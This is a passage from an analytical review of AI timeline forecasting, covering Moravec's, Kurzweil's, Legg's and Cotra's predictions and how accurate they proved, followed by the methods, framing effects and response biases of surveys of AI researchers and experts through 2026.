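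The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced, noting in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that Moravec's examples came from fields such as vision and speech. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they looked limited by computing power, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster machines would not obviously help. Hanson also pointed out an odd implication, that if computing power sets the pace, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

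Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with 100-MIPS workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when ordinary machines reach 100 million MIPS. If the funder fires all but ten and spends the savings on supercomputers, the remaining ten have enough computing power in year 14. But Moravec doubted that they could do enough trial and error by then. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got far more computing power. He claimed only that computing power was the limiting factor "under current circumstances", which is much weaker than a law connecting hardware to intelligence.

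Moravec's hardware forecast has proved very close for an extrapolation across a factor of a million. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in 2025 at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. The match is loose, because the card reaches that speed only on work that splits into many similar pieces, and the price excludes the rest of the computer. Moravec had also assumed a general-purpose machine, while Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the paper, thought specialised chips might reach the target first.

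No one can turn that card into a human-level mind. The fastest supercomputer passed 100 trillion operations per second in 2005, so by Moravec's estimate, anyone who could afford such a machine has had hardware equivalent to a brain for two decades. Price was therefore not the only obstacle. Armstrong and Sotala criticized forecasts of this kind because forecasters seldom show that no new insights are needed, and that criticism applies here.

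Moravec made separate forecasts for hardware and capability. He expected the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He compared the growth of machine capability to a flood rising over a landscape, which had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks (locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction) "within another half century". That puts human-level machines around 2048, so this forecast can't be judged yet.

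### Kurzweil's dates and his record

The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalized from the falling price of computation to a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the price and capacity of information technologies follow smooth exponential curves because each generation of tools helps to build the next. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He used these curves to predict that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose 2045 as the year in which new machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

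Neither date has arrived, so people judge how far to trust them by Kurzweil's other predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s, has long lists of these for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded the 2009 list himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Stuart Armstrong, whose study of 95 AI predictions appeared in the previous section, recruited volunteers to grade it for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), and a second group graded it through Youtopia, a volunteering website. Armstrong did the same for the 2019 list in 2020.

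| Predictions for | Graders | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | About 24% | About 65% |

Kurzweil called the remaining 12% of his list "partially correct". Most of the volunteers' remaining answers were "cannot decide". The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their individual judgements, so a statement that many people graded counts for more.

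Lenient timing explains part of the gap between 86% and 42% on the same book, which is too wide to come from a few disputed facts. Kurzweil counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years and had made them for decades, not single years. Translating telephones, for instance, were barely on sale in 2009.

More of it comes from how Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. He marked as correct his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also marked as correct his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, because some military units had them. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier grading of ten predictions, Armstrong remarked that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

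The graders also divided the text differently. If three statements depend on a fourth that proves false, one grader may record a single miss and another four. Volunteers could also get facts wrong, since someone who has never heard of a military eye display will mark that prediction false. These problems don't make Kurzweil's 86% credible, because two groups of outside graders, working separately, both put him below half. The 86% was also his second favourable assessment of the book. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier one, in which he marked 102 of 108 predictions entirely or essentially correct.

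It is harder to say whether 30% to 42% accuracy is poor. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so they cannot be given a Brier score, and nobody knows what share another informed person would have got right. Armstrong thought even 30% was well above chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But the list mixes bold claims with safe ones, and both count equally. For example, Kurzweil wrongly predicted that drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys, and correctly predicted in the next clause that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

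Volunteers who assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five, all of which they rated false. All five were about convincing virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a touch environment that feels real. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. One reader of the 2009 results noticed that Kurzweil's 2019 list overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did better on software. Computer chips made from carbon nanotubes never appeared, while speech recognition and machine translation arrived close to schedule. Kurzweil's curves describe how much computing a dollar buys, not what engineers will make the chips from or what people will want to do with them.

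One of his forecasts about AI itself has come true. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess suited his method unusually well because programs had improved steadily for decades as they searched more positions.

### The bet on the Turing test

In 2002, Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

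The test set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) is much harder than Turing's five-minute version. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as most of the real people. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games therefore doesn't settle the wager. Kurzweil rejected the result when the chatbot Eugene Goostman "passed" a short test in 2014. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

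The bet was still open in late 2026, with three years to run. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to forecasters on Metaculus, who gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025. If he wins, he will have been right about a milestone in conversation that he regards as a sign of human-level intelligence, but a system could pass the test and still be unable to do many jobs.

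### Legg's probability distribution

Kurzweil and Moravec gave dates, while Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, gave something closer to the probability distribution that a proper forecast requires. In a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) recalled that he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025" for ten years. When he tried to quantify his beliefs, his most likely year was still about 2025, but his expected value was slightly later, at 2028. He gave a 90% chance that the year would fall between 2018 and 2036.

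Legg used the trend in computing power differently from Moravec. He forecast that the fastest supercomputer would perform about $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020 (Frontier was the first to do so on the standard ranking, in 2022). He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the remaining question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce systems able to fill the role of the brain's cortex, and his date depended on that guess as much as on the trend in computing power.

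In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, objected that the interval was too narrow. He said that other people with similar expertise in AI and neuroscience gave very different dates, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed strongly. Shulman argued that Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before putting 90% on an eighteen-year window. Legg replied that few people followed all the relevant fields and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted that his sample might be unrepresentative.

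Two years later he said that his forecast was unchanged, but he told an interviewer that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That left a 10% chance of a date after 2050, whereas his earlier interval had left at most 10% after 2036. He also predicted that by the end of 2019 there would be an "impressive proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The usual candidate for this system is Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that used one network for text, images and robot control. It was about three years late and did not process sound.

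Legg's central date has hardly moved since, while most people in the field have revised theirs. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds that, by that year, an agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. "Roughly human level" in 2009 could have meant either, and if it meant full AGI, his date has slipped to the early 2030s.

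### From running a brain to training a model

Moravec calculated the computing power needed to run a brain-like program once it exists. Modern neural networks are created by training, in which a computer adjusts the network over an enormous number of examples. This takes far more computation than running the trained network for a second or a day. Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to do the learning, and the makers to then copy the results into every robot. But he did not account for the computation needed for this learning when he estimated his date.

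Computing power was central to the 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report forecasts *transformative AI*, which she defined in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of about 25. A system could match a person on every mental task without meeting this economic threshold.

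The hard part is estimating how much computation training would take. One guess is the amount a brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations per second, a brain would perform about $10^{23}$ operations. OpenAI used about that much computation to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the model was nowhere near human level. So either the brain does much more computation than Moravec thought, or it learns from experience much more efficiently than GPT-3 did, perhaps because evolution gave it a head start.

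Cotra therefore used several anchors and weighted them by plausibility. The smallest was the computation involved in learning over a human lifetime, and the largest was all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, which comes to more than $10^{40}$ operations. In between, she considered networks that do about as much computation as a brain, with training "horizons" of different lengths. The horizon is how long a system must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Feedback is immediate for predicting the next word but may take years for running a company. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a day multiplies the computation needed for training by 86,400.

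She then forecast how quickly developers would close the gap. Her inputs were the growth in spending on a single training run, the fall in the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers reach the same result with less computation. Multiplied together, these give the yearly growth $g$ in "effective" computation, and the year of arrival is

$$T = t_0 + \frac{\log(R/A)}{\log g}$$

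This is Moravec's formula, except that it uses a yearly growth factor instead of a doubling time, and $R$ and $A$ stand for the computation in a whole training run. Cotra's model gave a median of about 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, drawing on John Crox's evaluation of an extended version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their main error was putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the measured figure was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

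The effect on the date is easy to work out if growth is constant from 2020:

| Computation needed, relative to GPT-3 | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| A million times | 2031 | 2026 |
| A billion times | 2036 | 2029 |
| A trillion times | 2042 | 2032 |

Cotra's median was later than any of these dates partly because some of her anchors, or estimates of the training compute required, were far more than a trillion times what GPT-3 used. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

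Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, halving every two and a half years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Her reasoning was sensible, but she should have adjusted towards a faster rate instead. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input.

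### Cotra's 2022 revision

Two years after the report, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022). Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022).

Cotra gave several reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, and she thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, which would reduce the computation required. AI had also progressed surprisingly fast. She listed possible regulation and the huge investments developers would need as reasons to expect a later date.

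This ten-year shift, at least, came largely from reconsidering old evidence, not from better language models. A comment on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective quotes the forecaster attributing the changes mostly to thinking and talking with people, "rather than updates from events in the world". The revision also came in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT.

She could have moved her dates even earlier using data that was already appearing. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer work suggested that it doubled every year. Other readers gave a reason for later dates. Her median model needed about 22 trillion pieces of training data, but one estimate put the public supply of text at 3.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language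 models process.

### Do biological quantities constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected this way of deriving dates in 2021. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about intelligence and algorithms, and how these combine to produce a working system. He argued that forecasters can chart the first but know almost nothing about the other two, and that not knowing either one is enough to make the date unreliable. He thought estimates of the brain's computation didn't solve this problem, because an artificial system may work quite differently and need far more or far less. Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones, so he thought AGI would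 probably arrive earlier than Cotra's date.

The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky is that AI progress has not needed a new paradigm so far. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress since 2020 has come mainly from more computation and measurable efficiency gains, as Cotra assumed. The largest surprise was the discovery around 2024 that models do much better if they compute for longer before answering, but Astral Codex Ten considers this too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. It also credits him with the right conclusion, since most current forecasts give dates before 2050.

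Another reply is that biology need not be a precise guide, because when effective computation grows about tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only one year. But Cotra's anchors ran from roughly $10^{23}$ to more than $10^{40}$ operations, and crossing that range takes about thirty years at the growth she expected. Biology alone therefore narrowed the date only to a thirty-year window, and the median's place within it depended on her judgement about how to weight the anchors. Astral Codex Ten answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date on its own. It leaves open whether this shows that the method works or that Cotra was lucky.

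Yudkowsky's objection has held up for algorithmic progress, one of the quantities he said nobody knew. Cotra's estimate of it caused most of the error in her forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist had made the related criticism that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and had mentioned this one in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had made the model too confident by using single numbers for key quantities instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

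The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but this doesn't vindicate the method, as is sometimes claimed, because both forecasts could be wrong. Crox could replace the assumed growth rates with measured ones because there are records of spending, prices and efficiency. He still had to assume how much computation transformative AI requires, because nobody has built it yet.

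## What have surveys of AI researchers said, and how far did their medians move?

A calculation like Cotra's depends on one forecaster's judgement about quantities that nobody can measure yet. Surveys collect the judgements of many AI researchers, usually without asking how they reached them. In the longest-running series, the median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months.

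### The main surveys

AI Impacts has run that series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), four times. The table lists it with the other main surveys since 2009.

| Survey | Fielded | Who answered | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | AI passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
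| ESPAI | 2016 | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | HLMI | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | Machines can do 90% of the tasks people are paid for | 2043 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 296 authors from the same two conferences as ESPAI | Machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
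| ESPAI | 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | HLMI | 2060 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI | 2024 | 1,580 authors from top AI venues | HLMI | Not in the announcement |
| LEAP, Wave 8 | 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | AGI, for non-physical work only | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The medians in the last column come from different groups of people answering different questions, so the move from 2040 in the first survey to 2061 in the 2016 one doesn't mean researchers had become more pessimistic. In the first survey, Seth Baum and his colleagues asked people who had chosen to attend an AGI conference about a conversation test. The respondents in 2016 were machine learning researchers in general, and the question covered every task that people do.

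In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, forecasts varied with who was asked, even though the question was the same. Attendees of AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, while a group of the most cited AI authors gave 2050. Ross Gruetzemacher and his colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018, when people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the general conferences. Forecasts in their survey also depended on how many tasks machines had to be able to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that they could do 99% within 50 years.

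People outside the field have tended to give earlier dates. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter by the AI governance research group GovAI, compares several surveys on this point. In a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts, who were readers of a news article about AI. GovAI's own 2018 survey of Americans had a median of 2026. That year is now almost over without high-level machine intelligence, although one missed date is weak evidence about the public's calibration.

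ESPAI is the best record of how forecasts changed because, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, the team has asked almost identical questions each time. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the 2024 survey with the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates kept moving earlier. The announcement gives no median, so medians can be compared only from 2016 to 2023. The 2024 answers were also old by the time they were published, since Katja Grace, who leads the survey, was still describing the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

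### How three answers become a curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three points on a curve, in either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years framing. The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues fit to these points is a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves for waiting times, with the density

$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years after the survey, $k$ controls the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches or shrinks it in time, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. $F(t)$, the chance that the event has happened by year $t$, is the area under the curve up to $t$. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through all three answers exactly, and software fits one that comes close.

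The team then averages the curves, year by year:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The published median is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. It need not be the date that the median respondent gave.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgement, because the respondents' answers don't determine which type of curve to use or how to combine the curves.

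The type of curve fitted to a respondent's answers can greatly change the forecast for dates beyond those the answers cover. Suppose a respondent gives an event a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 40% within 50 years. A gamma curve comes within about one percentage point of all three answers. So does a log-normal curve, which is also commonly used for waiting times and has a longer tail. The gamma curve puts the median at 70 years and the log-normal puts it at 74. But the gamma curve reaches 90% after about 250 years, and the log-normal only after about 550.

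Extrapolation is a concern for forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents in the fixed-years group usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the median for anyone in that group who gave less than a 50% chance within 50 years is an extrapolation. In 2023, the average FAOL curve reached 50% after 93 years.

The method of combining the curves can matter more for the median. Suppose three respondents have medians of 10, 40 and 100 years, and each thinks the event has a constant chance of happening per year (the simplest gamma curve). The middle median is 40 years and the average of the three is 50, but the average curve reaches 50% after only 31 years. The respondents put the chance of the event happening by then at about 88%, 42% and 19%, which average to about 50%.

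If the third respondent says "never" instead of 100 years, the middle respondent's median is still 40, but the average curve now takes 45 years to reach 50%. Averaging curves doesn't always produce earlier dates than taking the middle respondent. The result depends on how many people expect the event very soon and how many expect it very late or not at all. Some actual respondents typed "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years. They report that the exact figure made no difference, which makes sense because any enormous number leaves almost no probability in the next few centuries.

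The team also had to clean the data. Some people answered "2033" when the question asked for a number of years, and the team converted these answers. For at least one question, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time. An event can't have a 40% chance of happening within ten years but only a 30% chance within twenty, so the team treated these answers as errors and removed them. Small changes of this kind can shift a published median slightly. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059, and it became 2060 after changes to the code and the data cleaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 as the median from the 2016 survey, where Grace and colleagues now give 2061.

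These choices affect the date a forecast gives more than how far it moved between 2022 and 2023, because the comparison uses the same method for both years. Moving the median by thirteen years would take a change in the respondents' answers or in the kind of people responding.

### The move between 2022 and 2023

| ESPAI survey | HLMI median | Years away | FAOL median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
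| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median wait for HLMI fell by seven years. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date moved only one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait fell by fourteen years, which moved the date thirteen years earlier. The wait shortened in both periods, although forecasters supposedly give the same number of years each time they are asked.

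The FAOL median fell much further, by 48 years, but that figure exaggerates the change in opinion. The median had risen by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, so more than half of the fall only reversed that rise. Compared with 2016, the 2023 median is 20 years earlier for FAOL and 14 years earlier for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the falls, using respondents who had received the fixed-probabilities version. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers, and found that both falls were statistically significant ($p = 0.0001$ for HLMI and $p = 0.0052$ for FAOL), meaning that differences this large would be very unlikely if opinion had not changed.

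Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the median HLMI date moved fourteen years earlier, but the date at which the average curve reached a 10% chance moved two years later. That 10% date was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. From 2016 to 2023, the gap between the 10% and 50% dates shrank from 36 years to 20. For FAOL, the 2023 survey also had an earlier median than the 2016 survey but a slightly later 10% date, 2037. Much of the movement therefore came from people bringing forward dates in the second half of the century, and relatively little of it concerned the next few years.

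Forecasts for narrower achievements moved less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay for a high school class. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were expected within about ten years, so their dates could hardly have moved by thirteen years, as the HLMI date did. But of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though researchers had brought forward the date for machines that can do everything. The surveys give little sign that respondents calculated their HLMI dates from their forecasts for individual tasks.

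The number of respondents grew almost fourfold in 2023, mainly because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. The shift in the median doesn't seem to come from the new venues attracting more optimistic researchers, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The larger sample also narrowed the confidence band around the average curve, which shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower band doesn't mean researchers had come to agree with each other.

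Respondents disagreed about as widely as before, though they may not have realised it. Asked in the 2023 survey how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

### How much the wording changes the date

In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), a gap of 69 years, though the two should arrive at nearly the same time. In the 2022 survey the gap was 104 years. Different people answered the two sets of questions in 2023 (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), but they were assigned at random, so the groups should have been similar, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size.

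The FAOL respondents may have given later dates because they had just thought about particular jobs, including an occupation they had to name as likely to be among the last automated. The most common category they named was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Thinking about the hardest jobs first could have biased their forecasts, but it could also have corrected them, since someone who considers only "every task" in the abstract can easily forget the difficult ones.

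The second framing effect depends on whether respondents give years or probabilities for the same event. In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. For HLMI, it uses dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, while most other questions use 50 years as the last date. The team introduced the 40 by mistake in an earlier survey and kept it so that results would stay comparable.

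Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate dates, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The official median of 2047 therefore combines quite different answers from two groups to what should be the same question. Their answers differ by 17 years, more than the 13-year change since 2022 that made the survey newsworthy.

The framing can't by itself explain the change between years, because both surveys used both versions. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022. But the effect of framing does make a statement such as "AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047" too precise, and the surveys are better evidence that forecasts shortened than they are for any particular date.

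A third way of asking gave a median close to the one for HLMI. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If someone had worked in an area for five years and thought it had covered 20% of the distance in that time, the area would need another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Robin Hanson had earlier favoured such questions because people can draw on experience to answer them.

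The projection covers one area at a time, but HLMI requires all of them, so the slowest area would set the date. This makes the projection too early. It also assumes a constant pace, which makes it too late, since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said it had been faster in the first. Its closeness to the HLMI median could be a coincidence.

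### Asking the same people twice

When two surveys sample different people, a shift in the median may reflect who answered rather than a change of opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* addressed this in 2019 by resurveying people who had taken the 2016 survey. Their combined median for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

Over three years, the panel's median wait grew from 46 years to 57, even though language models were improving quickly. The change was not statistically significant, and the panel was small. Individual forecasts were so wide that a few people changing their answers could have moved the median by that much. Researchers whom the team first contacted in 2019 gave a median of 2060, close to the 2016 result.

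Opinion seems to have been roughly stable until 2022. The fourteen-year move toward later dates shows how noisy these medians are, and is not good evidence that researchers were revising their forecasts. The thirteen-year move toward earlier dates after 2022 is about the same size, but more credible because the sample was much larger. However, AI Impacts compared two groups of respondents, while the 2019 exercise had the advantage of following the same people.

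### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. In a discussion of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that this response rate was too low to trust. The reader argued that many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI risk, and that these researchers may have been less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently.

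Part of Grace's reply, in the AI Impacts FAQ, is that a 15% response rate is normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but researchers sending more than 20,000 invitations, about as many as AI Impacts sent, could expect around 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but not that the 85% who didn't respond would have agreed with those who did.

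Her evidence about how people joined and left the survey is more useful. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have decided whether to take part based on their views on risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Few people, therefore, could have dropped out in disgust at the questions about human extinction.

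AI Impacts keeps its survey short by sending most questions to a random fraction of respondents. Only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the HLMI question because the others were not shown it. Some complaints about missing answers overlook this.

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

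That is a good answer to the objection about risk, but it doesn't directly test whether the dates are biased. Researchers with no interest in safety might still be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI if they expect that future to arrive soon. Suppose people who expect HLMI earlier than the field's true median were one and a half times as likely to respond as people who expect it later. They would make up 60% of the sample, so the field's true median would be the sample's 60th percentile. Because the forecasts are so spread out, that could be many years later than the sample's median.

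Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. A sample that represented them fully would have produced a slightly earlier date. Women were also less likely to respond, at 66% of the average rate. They expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted, so their lower response rate can't have distorted the results much.

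Participation bias is also less likely to distort the change between surveys than the dates themselves, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out when one median is compared with another. To explain the thirteen-year move, the bias would have to have grown between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. This is possible, since ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and could have made enthusiasts keener to answer. The check on the original two conferences would not detect this, because it compares venues, not respondents with non-respondents. But only a large change in who responds would produce a shift of that size.

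### What the 2026 expert panel forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and from superforecasters, who are selected for their record of accurate short-run predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey wave, from April and May 2026, which included a question about AGI.

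Its definition of AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. It is harder in others, because the system must beat people who are unusually good at their jobs and must be on sale.

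The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

It is tempting to report this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. The overall probability for any year $t$ before 2100 is

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before } 2100)$$

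which gives the following:

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% ($0.5/0.8$), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the conditional chance rises evenly between those dates, the overall median is about 2057. This is approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't necessarily give the same result as multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median.

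Superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does arrive by then. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047, so their overall median is later.

AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the LEAP panelists agree that it has, not when a system passes a test or benchmark. Respondents therefore have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. An expert who thinks a system will meet the definition in 2045, but that most of the panel will take five years to accept it, should answer 2050. An expert who expects the panel to be too easily impressed should give an earlier date than their own. The institute reworded an earlier LEAP report after readers objected that it had presented forecasts of panel opinion as plain probabilities of events.

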